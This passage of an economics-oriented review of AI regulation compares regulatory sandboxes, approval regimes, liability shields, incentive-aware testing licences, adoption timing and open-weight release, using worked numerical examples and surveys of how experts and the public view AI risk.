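Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule offers a better worst-case guarantee than the sandbox. The firm might know nothing that the regulator does not, so no rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by running the project itself. The sandbox always achieves at least that much. If the firm continues to the limit, the result is the same as if the regulator had run the project. If the firm stops earlier, it must have learned something discouraging. A more cautious regulator with the same information would also have wanted to stop, so the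 firm's knowledge has made society better off.

The limit is necessary because of what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. When a technology's harms are rare and severe, each month without a disaster makes the firm slightly more confident, and it may continue while the danger is still far too high for society. In the worked example, a developer with liability capped at its revenue releases the system when the probability of harm is below 67%, although release is worthwhile for society only below 20%. If a few months without harm lowered the developer's estimate from 70% to 65%, it would release the system, at an expected loss to society of 22.5 per user. A regulator that cannot see the developer's evidence cannot tell this case from one in which the estimate has fallen to 5%.

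Koh and Sanguanmoo reply directly to the argument that developers should release their systems and learn from experience. They find that "a little learning is dangerous" and can leave society worse off than no learning at all. Without a firm limit, the possible loss is unbounded if the harm from a dangerous technology grows fast enough relative to the benefit from a safe one.

They also explain why a sandbox should not subsidise its members. A firm that earns a bonus for each further step has a reason to ignore bad news. Other rules can match the sandbox's worst-case guarantee, but any that don't alternate between taxes and subsidies pay firms to continue and never do better than the sandbox.

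The result holds only if the developer loses something when the technology proves dangerous. In the worked example, an unregulated developer would still gain 5 per user from a harmful system, so it would continue to the limit whatever it knew. The limit would still protect society, but society would not benefit from the developer's knowledge. Even with capped liability, the developer would stop if it learned that the system was harmful.

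Guerreiro and colleagues reach recommendations similar to Koh and Sanguanmoo's from quite different assumptions. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, developers see the same evidence as the regulator but interpret it differently, and they can withdraw their systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a shared starting point, private evidence and irreversible steps. This agreement makes the case for limits stronger than either model does alone. But a rule designed for the worst case may hold back a firm with excellent evidence of safety, and Koh and Sanguanmoo say worst-case reasoning is often a poor guide to policy. They defend it here because the possible losses are so large, but add that regulators can still set limits too strictly or too loosely.

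### Rules that make dishonest testing unprofitable

Approval also depends on test results, and a developer has a strong incentive to improve those results even in ways that don't make its system safer. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can design a scheme that only compliant developers would want to enter. The regulator sees only how a system behaves on a limited sample of tests, while the developer knows how it behaves in general.

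In their scheme, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. How much the developer can earn under the licence depends on the test results. For example, better results might raise the maximum price it may charge. The regulator designs the menu so that a developer whose system breaks the rules cannot expect to recover the fee under any licence, while every compliant developer can expect a profit under at least one.

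Suppose the rule requires more than 80% accuracy. The developer's stake could grow by 20% after each correct answer and shrink by 80% after each wrong one. A developer whose system is right 80% of the time would break even on average, and one whose system is right 90% of the time would gain an average of 10% per question. The regulator doesn't need to decide from a small sample whether the system complies, because developers with poor systems expect to lose money and so don't take the test.

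Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if every mixture of forbidden systems is also forbidden and the set of forbidden test behaviour includes its own boundary. Many sensible rules fail the first condition. Suppose a medical chatbot may give wrong answers to no more than 12% of men and no more than 12% of women. One system is wrong for 20% of men and no women, and another is wrong for 20% of women and no men. Both break the rule, but a developer that assigns each user to one of them with equal probability complies, because only 10% of each group get wrong answers.

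No menu of bets can exclude both systems and admit the mixture, because the mixture's expected return from any licence is the average of the two systems' expected returns. If neither system's expected return covers the fee, the mixture's does not either. The same problem usually arises when a regulator rejects any system that fails a single item on a checklist, because some mixtures of failing systems then pass.

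A regulator can respond by also forbidding the mixtures, which excludes some compliant developers. Or it can replace the checklist with a single weighted score, but a good result on one item could then hide a bad result on another.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues trained two systems to tell land birds from water birds on photographs in which 95% of the water birds appeared against water. One system often relied on the background, which the rule forbade. The entry fee was 15 and the largest possible licence was worth 250. The compliant system's licence grew to the maximum, while the other system never recovered its fee. The difference came mostly from hard cases, such as water birds on land.

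The scheme depends on what developers expect, so optimism weakens it too. A developer that wrongly believed its system complied would pay the fee and enter the market, although the test results would then limit what it could charge. A regulator that can refuse approval does not need developers to judge their own systems correctly.

### If the regulator is wrong

The case for approval assumes that the regulator's beliefs are correct. Guerreiro and colleagues follow earlier economists in judging welfare by the planner's beliefs, so the optimist is mistaken by construction. If the correct probability in the worked example is 0.1, immediate release is worth 5 per user to society, but the regulator blocks it.

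The following table compares the two policies over both periods, with the test covering 18% of the population. The optimist bears full liability, releases the system to everyone, and withdraws it if it proves harmful.

| Correct probability of harm | Society's result if the regulator, who believes 0.4, decides | Society's result if the optimist, who believes 0.1, decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +8.1 | −18 |
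| 0.1 | +28.4 | +63 |

Society loses 26.1 if the developer decides when the regulator is right, and 34.6 if the regulator decides when the developer is right. Approval is therefore the better policy only if the regulator has at least a 57% chance of being right. The case for approval would be stronger if the developer could not pay damages in full or if the harm were irreversible. Still, the optimality result is no reason to think that regulators' estimates are better than developers'.

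### Regulators who fear blame

Regulators may also have their own reasons for caution. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi 2020) models an agency that expects politicians, journalists and campaigners to judge it once the truth about a product is known. The agency has no probabilities and tries to minimize its worst possible mistake.

In the worked example, society loses 40 per user if the agency approves a harmful system and 10 per user if it rejects a harmless one. Suppose critics blame the agency in proportion to these losses. If it approves the system for a share y of the population, the average loss per person is 40y if the system is harmful and 10 × (1 − y) if it is harmless. The agency minimizes the larger loss by setting y at 20%, where both equal 8.

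The 20% that Malladi's agency chooses is close to the planner's 18%, but the planner chose a partial release in order to learn from it. The agency would choose 20% even if the truth would emerge anyway and nobody would learn anything from the partial release. It would also choose 20% if the probability of harm were only 1%, when the planner would release the system to everyone. An agency's support for sandboxes is therefore weak evidence that they produce useful information.

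Malladi then allows firms to run costly trials and report only the successes. The agency may grant some access to a firm that presents no evidence. It may also never grant full access, even to a firm willing to prove that its product is better than what people already use.

Fear of blame does not always lead to delay. Milton Friedman argued that regulators worry only about approving bad products, because nobody notices the good ones they reject. But Malladi cites research by Daniel Carpenter suggesting that patient groups have made wrongful delays by the American drug regulator more visible. AI developers and their customers could put similar pressure on an AI regulator.

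### Captured regulators and weak standards

Large firms may also persuade a regulator to serve their interests, which economists call regulatory capture. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant risk but leave it out of their model. A captured regulator could approve dangerous systems from established firms or reject safe ones from their rivals. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a legal review of financial sandboxes in which regulators became "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the products they had selected.

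More competition among firms might not help the regulator. In work that Guerreiro and colleagues describe, Callander and Li study firms that know more than the regulator about a new technology. Established firms profit from existing products, so, like the regulator, they want only innovations that improve on those products. New firms have no such profits to lose and recommend approval whenever it benefits them. With more competition, the regulator receives less reliable advice and approves fewer beneficial innovations.

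A standard can also reduce safety if it is too weak and applies to the wrong firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the final product.

Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The following table shows what happens under different rules.

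| Rule | Safety added by the general developer | Safety added by the specialist | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Final product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| General system must reach 0.6, final product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The standard of 0.9 leads the general developer to stop investing in safety, even though the product already exceeds it, because it guarantees that the specialist will make up for any safety the general developer leaves out. With standards for each firm, the product becomes safer and both firms earn more than they would without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

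Guerreiro and colleagues model only one developer, so this problem cannot arise in their analysis. In practice, a regulator could cause it by testing homework tutors with too low a pass mark and ignoring the general-purpose models behind them.

### The comparison with medicines

Drug regulation is the most familiar form of staged testing with approval. Guerreiro and colleagues compare their policy to it because drug regulators require trials and approve a medicine only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat American drug trials as an example of an adaptive limit, since regulators let a company test a drug on more people in each phase and stop the trials if the results are bad. Drug regulation suggests that a government can run such a system for decades in an industry that depends on innovation.

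Staged testing may not work as well for AI as it does for drugs. Most of a drug's side effects appear in the people who take it, so doctors know whom to examine, whereas the people harmed by an AI system may never have used it. If a tester uses a chatbot to defraud a stranger, interviewing the tester is unlikely to reveal the harm.

A drug trial also examines a particular treatment for a particular disease, but foundation models, the systems behind most current AI products, can act as chatbots, programmers or research assistants. Ramakrishnan describes them as among the most general-purpose technologies ever devised. A regulator would learn little about a model's use in cyberattacks from testing it as a homework tutor. Developers also continue to improve models after their initial training, so the regulator would have to decide which changes required a new test.

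Even drug trials may measure the wrong thing. Malladi gives the example of a heart drug that a regulator judges by its effect on cholesterol. The company may already know that the drug lowers cholesterol, and the trial may not show whether it prevents heart disease. An AI benchmark could have the same weakness if it measured how often a model refused dangerous requests in a laboratory rather than how much harm it caused in use.

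Delay is another concern. According to Malladi, Carpenter found that American regulators took a long time to review drugs after companies had finished their trials, but eventually approved nearly all of them. A year's delay matters less for a medicine that doctors will prescribe for decades than for an AI model that its developer will replace within months.

An AI regulator would also have to catch up with the industry it supervised. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 count in which companies had developed 71 large AI models on their own and governments had developed two. Until a government caught up, its regulator would depend on developers for much of the evidence it used to judge them.

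## The case for early release with limited liability

The main argument for early release is that some of the evidence a regulator needs to judge a system may not exist until many people use it. The argument for limiting liability is that developers often collect only a fraction of what their systems are worth to others, so making them pay for all the harm they cause could deter them from releasing useful systems as well as dangerous ones. Both arguments are stronger when the developer can withdraw the system if the release goes badly, which is not always possible.

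### What people learn only from wide use

A laboratory test of an AI homework tutor can measure how often it gives wrong answers, but not how exams, teaching and motivation change once every pupil has one. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that laboratories can detect only a system's direct effects, not those that arise as people adapt to it. An AI tutor might discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, yet help them in the long run through personalised teaching, so a short trial could lead a regulator to hold back a good product. A social media algorithm might instead look harmless until millions of people have changed their habits. Economic Policy's summary of the argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds misinformation and job losses to the harms that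 are hard to assess without real deployment.

Gans's model has two periods, and society chooses what share of people use AI in the first. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm is discovered equals that share, so if half the population uses it, the chance is 50%. Society can observe only evidence of harm, so if none appears, AI may be safe, or too few people may have used it to reveal the harm.

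In the worked example, each user gains 10, and a harmful system does 50 of harm per user, 5 to each of ten parties. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.3 and the two periods count equally. Releasing the system to everyone gives society an expected loss of 5 per user in the first period. But it also reveals whether the system is harmful, so society has a 70% chance of gaining 10 per user in the second. The expected total is −5 + 7 = +2 per user. A society that ignored what it would learn would expect to lose 5 per user in each period and would not release the system.

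In general, society should release the system to everyone if

µ < (1 + δ) × b / (d + δ × b),

where µ is the probability of harm, b the benefit per user, d the damage per user and δ the weight on the second period relative to the first. The limit in the example is one third, compared with 0.2 for a society that ignores learning.

A small trial would be useless in this model. If 18% of the population used the system and no harm appeared, the probability of harm would fall only from 0.30 to 0.26. That is still too high for wide release, so society would have borne the cost of the trial for nothing. The first release is worthwhile only if it reaches more than 71% of the population.

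Guerreiro and colleagues favour small trials because they assume that the first few testers greatly increase the chance of learning something, and that a test can show either that a system is safe or that it is harmful. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the type of harm. A few hundred testers might be enough to find out whether a chatbot writes convincing scam messages, but they could not show whether chatbots make a whole country trust the news less.

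The limit of one third also holds only if withdrawal ends the harm. If the release can't be undone, a society that would otherwise release the system to everyone becomes more cautious, because its first users may be stuck with something harmful, while a society that would otherwise release it to nobody may start with some users to learn. At a probability of 0.22, for example, releasing it to everyone would lose 1 per user in each period, but releasing it to 44% of the population would have an expected gain of 0.7 per household, even if those users could never stop. This works only for borderline systems, and at a probability of 0.25 no irreversible release is worthwhile.

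Gans's practical advice is more cautious than the reversible version of the model. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he expects some of AI's unintended consequences to be difficult to reverse, and recommends more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. This is an argument against pausing AI development, but it is closer to staged testing than to immediate wide release.

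### Liability when others receive most of the benefit

Gans's model contains a planner but no developer, so it cannot show who should pay for the harm. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a firm that first runs costly trials with public results. As evidence accumulates, the firm abandons the product, continues testing or begins to sell it. After the launch, more evidence arrives at no direct cost, possibly at a different rate, and enough bad news leads to withdrawal.

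The best policy sets three thresholds for confidence that the product is good. Trials should stop if confidence falls to the lowest threshold, and sales should begin if it reaches the highest. A product already on sale should leave the market if confidence falls to the middle one.

An unregulated firm in this model launches immediately and never withdraws, because it earns as much from a bad product as from a good one. Full liability solves the problem if the firm also collects the whole benefit of a good product. If others receive part of that benefit, a fully liable firm abandons trials too early, launches too late and withdraws too soon, because it pays for all the trials and all the harm but collects only some of the benefit.

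A simplified version of the worked example shows how much liability the developer should face. The probability of harm is 0.4, and a regulator approves any system that passes a trial. Harmless systems pass 90% of the time and harmful ones 15% of the time. A system therefore has a 60% chance of passing, and one that passes has a 10% chance of being harmful. Each approved system is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 per user to society, so the trial is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 before its costs. The developer pays those costs and, by assumption, suffers none of the harm itself. It has the right incentive to run the trial if it also expects to gain 3 before those costs.

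| Developer's revenue per user | Developer's expected gain from the trial without liability | Payment per user of a harmful system that reduces this gain to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 50 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | None, as the gain is already too low |

Without liability, a developer that collected the whole 10 would spend up to 6 on a trial worth 3, so it should pay for the full harm of 50. A developer that collected only 5 would have the right incentive without liability. If it had to pay the full 50, it would expect to gain nothing and would never run the trial.

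For this reason, Henry and colleagues would keep liability when the benefits to others are small. The regulator can then set the ideal standards for approval and withdrawal, and liability discourages firms from spending too much on trials. When the benefits to others are large enough, Henry and colleagues would remove liability and make the regulator more lenient than would otherwise be ideal. For the developer that collects only 3, an easier trial would raise the chance of approval and therefore the expected reward for running the trial. A subsidy for trials would also raise that reward, without increasing the number of harmful systems approved, and Henry and colleagues accept that subsidies would weaken the case for leniency.

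They still have the regulator control both launch and withdrawal when the firm faces no liability, because the firm would never withdraw a bad product on its own. They also assume the firm can always pay what it owes, so they do not consider the inability to pay that led Guerreiro and colleagues to require tests.

Henry and colleagues find the same pattern in existing law. Governments regulate ordinary consumer products, which bring little benefit to outsiders, mainly through liability. Drugs can bring large public benefits, and their makers face strict trials but few successful lawsuits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several governments protected vaccine makers from liability while pressing regulators for quick approval, the approach that would be best under the model.

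Their aircraft example is less reassuring, because a regulator can be lenient without having chosen the best level of leniency. As evidence of leniency, they report that one manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft, and that the Boeing 737 MAX went from first flight to certification in 394 days. Two 737 MAX planes later crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

AI developers differ in how much of their products' value they collect. The maker of a free chatbot may collect very little, while the maker of a specialised business tool with no close rival may collect nearly all of it. Henry and colleagues suggest that weak competition in digital markets strengthens the case for liability, because it lets firms collect more of the benefit. On this reasoning, a liability shield for every AI developer would be too broad.

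### Shields in return for certification or disclosure

A liability shield makes a developer's costs more predictable. If lawmakers granted the shield only to developers that obtained a safety certificate or published specified information, developers would have a reason to have their systems tested. The public would gain information before release instead of compensation afterwards.

American courts have long argued about a similar bargain called preemption, a doctrine under which a federal agency's approval protects a manufacturer from certain lawsuits. The Supreme Court accepted this protection for medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008 and rejected it for drugs in *Wyeth v. Levine* a year later. Supporters of preemption argued that lawsuits discourage drug research. Opponents replied that the threat of lawsuits makes companies disclose dangers sooner and withdraw harmful drugs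 voluntarily.

The opponents' reply is stronger for AI because a certificate can cover only the dangers that the tests can detect. In the example above, 15% of harmful systems pass the trial. With a full shield, the developer of one of these systems would earn as much as the developer of a harmless one, so it would have no financial reason to look for the harm that the trial missed, or to withdraw the system if it found any. The loss of liability matters little when tests work well, because few harmful systems receive a certificate, but liability may be the only incentive left to guard against dangers that the tests cannot detect.

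Henry and colleagues avoid much of this problem by assuming that all evidence is public, so the regulator can order a withdrawal. But an AI company can study its users' conversations, which a regulator usually can't do. Similarly, Merck learned of heart risks from its painkiller Vioxx after the drug's approval but did not report some of the evidence, and later faced large damages. Henry and colleagues note that liability for approved drugs is otherwise rare. A liability shield for AI could likewise lapse if the developer hid what it knew, although a developer could still keep the shield by deliberately not looking for evidence of harm.

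*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) studies how a firm divides limited resources between finishing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. The results of any investigation become public. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. It can then investigate, try to ban the product, or, if there is proof of harm, fine the firm up to the amount of its profit.

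They find that any rules that lead the regulator to the best decisions also leave the firm with no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is below the product's total value, the regulator allows the product while its harm is unknown, so the only effect evidence can have on the firm is a fine. If the expected harm is higher, the regulator bans the product while its harm is unknown, and the firm could avoid the ban by showing that the harm was tolerable. But the regulator will investigate hard enough only if it can impose the largest possible fine, which would take the firm's whole profit.

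To make the firm investigate, the regulator must threaten to ban the product even without proof of harm, and fines must be limited so that the firm keeps some profit if the product proves tolerable. This supports limiting liability in return for evidence, but only if the threat of a ban is credible. The threat is not credible when the product's expected harm is less than its value to consumers, because the regulator would not want to ban it.

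The threat also has a drawback, because the regulator will sometimes ban good products. In one set of examples, a product brings consumers a value of 1 and the firm a profit of 1. Encouraging the firm to investigate is worthwhile if the expected harm is 1.65, and the firm then devotes 38% of its resources to investigating. If the expected harm is 1.49, leaving all the investigation to the regulator is better.

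Competition can lower or raise the chance that harm is found. In another example, a monopolist devotes 47.5% of its resources to investigating harm. If two firms compete for the whole market and luck plays little part in who wins, neither investigates. If luck plays a large part, each devotes about 31%, and the chance that at least one finds the harm rises to 52%. To illustrate the pressure on AI developers, Figueroa and colleagues note that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, never delivered them, and later disbanded the team.

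### The case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches a very different conclusion from Gans. In its model, a new technology such as AI can replace an older one in every sector of the economy, and its productivity grows faster. Nobody knows whether a disaster, such as a wave of disinformation or cyberattacks, will happen. If one does, it arrives at a random time, and some sectors that use AI can't switch back to the older technology and suffer lasting damage.

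Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Their confidence rises at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use AI, so slow adoption reduces output somewhat without slowing learning about the risk.

A sector should adopt AI once its extra output today exceeds

µ × λ × η × the lasting loss from being trapped,

where µ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η (eta) is the chance that the sector could not switch back. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero, and sectors should adopt AI as soon as it became more productive than the old technology.

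In the main example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using AI could not switch back to the old technology, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If AI's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old technology, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60.

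A more promising technology should spread more slowly, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result depends on the damage being large. If the damage from a disaster in a sector would be less than what AI produces there, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

The 60-year figure also depends heavily on the discount rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the present value of damage that grows forever is 71 times the first year's damage if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. A slightly higher discount rate would greatly reduce the second multiple, so the direction of the result is more informative than the number of years.

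In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax on AI would delay them, but it could not correct the order in which sectors adopt. For example, social media companies might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy, and so be among the first to adopt when they should be among the last. They therefore suggest letting low-damage sectors adopt freely while barring the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no supervised trial.

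### Learning by use or by waiting

The two models differ mainly in where knowledge comes from. Gans calls the process in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning", because people become better informed without using the technology. The next table shows the worked example under both kinds of learning. With lab learning, the truth emerges after one period regardless of use. With learning from use, it is certain to emerge after one period only if everyone uses the system, and partial use lowers the chance of discovering harm, as in Gans's model. The numbers in brackets are society's expected gain per household over both periods.

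| Source of knowledge | Can society undo the release? | Best policy if the probability of harm is 0.15 | Best policy if the probability of harm is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Yes | Release to everyone (11) | Wait (7) |
| Waiting | No | Wait (8.5) | Wait (7) |
| Use | Yes | Release to everyone (11) | Release to everyone (2) |
| Use | No | Release to 71% (5.5) | Never release (0) |

At a probability of 0.3, society should release a reversible system to everyone if people can learn only from using it, and to nobody at first if they can learn by waiting. At 0.15, reversibility matters more, and releasing a system to everyone is best whenever society can undo the release.

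Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since researchers can measure a model's hacking ability before it goes on sale, but much less plausible for effects on schools or jobs. A country can also learn by waiting while others use the system, but this doesn't work if every country waits. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might reveal dangers or ways to use the technology safely, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

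People also disagree about what society can undo. Switching off one homework tutor is easy, but Acemoglu and Lensman warn that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Gans adds that withdrawal is harder if no good alternative exists. In nuclear power, for example, military needs shaped the early choice of reactor designs, and the industry then found it hard to switch to others. Gans would therefore fund research on several kinds of AI, including some that are not currently popular, so that a regulator has a safer alternative.

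### When withdrawal is possible but costly

Most releases can be at least partly undone, but at a cost. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studies activities that a regulator can reverse at a cost. As in Gans's model, people learn the effects only if the activity goes ahead. The regulator should block it in advance only if its expected value is negative and the cost of undoing it is above a threshold.

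In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.3, and a release is worth 2 per user if withdrawal is free. The developer will have to withdraw the system 30% of the time, so the release remains worthwhile as long as withdrawal costs less than about 6.7 per user.

The developer may be able to raise the cost of withdrawal. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that firms facing a possible order to withdraw make their activities harder to undo than is best for society. They give the example of Facebook, which began integrating WhatsApp with its own platform after regulators had approved the purchase, making a break-up more expensive. An AI company could do the same by building its model into hospital records or other firms' software. If this raised the cost of withdrawal from 5 to 20 per user, the release in the earlier numerical example would go from a gain of 0.5 to a loss of 4. A regulator that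 allows early release may therefore need to limit how deeply the system becomes embedded during the first stage.

The threat of withdrawal can also deter good releases. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.15, withdrawal costs the developer 20 per user, and the developer earns 1 per user in each period. The developer expects to earn 1.85 and to spend 3 on withdrawal, so it does not release the system, even though the release would be worth 8 to society.

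A promise never to order a withdrawal would persuade the developer to go ahead, but the release would be worth only 5 to society, because a harmful system would stay in use. Compensating the developer for the cost of withdrawal would be better, because it would preserve the full 8. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also recommend compensation where governments can provide it. Where they can't, a promise to be lenient, or not to review the activity at all, may be better than losing the activity.

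### Open weights and rival releases

A developer that publishes a model's weights can never withdraw the model. It also can no longer monitor how people use the model, so it may learn less from the release. Both are reasons for caution, but withholding the weights may not keep a similar model away from the most dangerous users.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how withholding an AI system affects attackers and defenders. A hostile government or a large criminal group may be able to steal the system's weights, train a copy on its answers, or use a rival's system. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's software often can't do any of these, although they could use the system to find and repair security flaws. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the system gives the adversaries an advantage.

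This is not enough to justify publication, because publication also helps opportunists who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can recall the copies. In a simplified version of the model, publication becomes better than controlled access once sophisticated adversaries can find substitutes quickly enough. But if opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe, controlled access is better however quickly those adversaries find them.

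Commey also considers giving the model to selected defenders first and publishing it later. This resembles staged testing, but its purpose is to let defenders prepare. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a head start of 1.72 years is the best policy, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards that skilled users can remove. In this example, adversaries take about a year on average to find a substitute, and the selected defenders need less than five months to put protections in place. The paper's formula then gives the defenders a 72% chance of finishing first. If the defenders needed two years on average and the adversaries needed three months, a one-year head start would succeed only 11% of the time.

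Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards is best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, and controlled access in 18%. These shares depend on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 8% of cases when the range is narrow and 32% when it is wide. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what a government should measure than for choosing a policy.

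The most important unknown is how long a determined adversary needs to find a substitute. Commey cites a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap in 2025 was six to ten months. Withholding a model may therefore delay adversaries less than it used to, but a model's release date does not show when an adversary can use it to build a working attack.

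Rival releases weaken the case for withholding a model but do not improve its developer's incentives. Commey notes that a developer may restrict access too much to protect its subscription revenue. It may also publish too readily if publication attracts customers or undercuts a competitor while third parties suffer the harm from misuse. Weak liability leaves that harm out of the developer's decision. A liability shield for published weights would be especially hard to justify under Henry and colleagues' reasoning, since they remove liability only when a regulator can still order a withdrawal after bad news.

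## Do developers and regulators disagree about risk, and can tests settle it?

Guerreiro and colleagues' case for letting a regulator decide on wide release depends on two assumptions: that developers expect less harm than everyone else, and that a trial on a limited group can produce evidence that changes the decision. Several recent surveys bear on the first assumption, though few of their respondents work for the leading developers. Evidence on the second comes from a few real releases, some arithmetic and a decade of experiments in financial regulation.

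### Are developers more optimistic?

In most surveys, AI specialists view AI more favorably than the public does. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and compared their answers with a British government survey from 2023. They found that 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) found a wider gap between 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public surveyed in 2025. They recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so their percentages may not hold for either group as a whole.

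Much of the gap between researchers and the public concerns AI's benefits. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked how AI might make people's lives worse, both groups chose the same top three answers: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public did not think AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

That disagreement differs from the one in the model, where everyone agrees on the benefit and the developer is optimistic only about the harm. It is also less of a problem for a regulator, because the price customers will pay is some evidence of a product's value to them, while no price measures the harm to bystanders.

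The gap can reverse when people are asked about a specific disaster. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The experts were much more worried than the public, and the median superforecaster said 70%.

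| Survey | Question | Specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Share who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| Loakman and Lin | Share who think AI's present effect on society is negative | 46% | 83% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Median probability of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 62% | 35% |

Most of these specialists do not decide when to release AI systems. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits the assumption that developers are optimistic. But Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article on the same survey, reports that about 3% of researchers in both industry and academia worried most about existential risk.

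In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked about growth and jobs, not harm. On average, economists put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%, superforecasters at 12.6% and the public at 18.1%.

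People within each group disagreed far more. Karger and colleagues combined the company employees and policy researchers into one group of AI experts, and the middle half of that group's estimates for the chance of slow progress ranged from 16.5% to 60%. If developers' views on harm vary as widely, "the optimistic developer" describes only some firms. That would strengthen the case for choosing limits on users over taxes, since a single tax rate works badly when developers' beliefs differ.

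Regulators' beliefs are even harder to find, and the closest evidence is a survey of 111 national-security practitioners and policymakers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of them saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the institute adds that 70% thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of biological weapons. One commentator in that piece had found less agreement among people who build biological AI models. O'Donovan and colleagues cite earlier sociological work suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step away. Developers may therefore differ from regulators in how sure they are as well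 as in how much harm they expect.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies took no new measures. Only nine of the experts came from frontier AI companies, too few to tell whether developers would agree.

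Some of the most serious warnings come from people with close ties to the developers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board. He expects that if superintelligence is built without better alignment, humans would permanently lose control of it, and most people could then die.

None of these surveys collected answers to the same question about harm from both the people who decide on releases and the officials who might regulate them. Developers are plausibly more optimistic, but nobody has measured the difference that the model depends on. Still, the case for approval doesn't depend entirely on that difference. Even a developer that shared society's beliefs would release too readily if it faced no liability or only capped liability, because other people would bear most of the harm.

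### Hidden beliefs and private information

A developer could disagree with a regulator because it is too optimistic, because it knows something the regulator doesn't, or because it is lying. Guerreiro and colleagues' result about taxes depends on lying, since an optimistic developer can lower its tax bill by misreporting its beliefs. Surveys can't measure how often firms would do this, because respondents' taxes don't depend on their answers.

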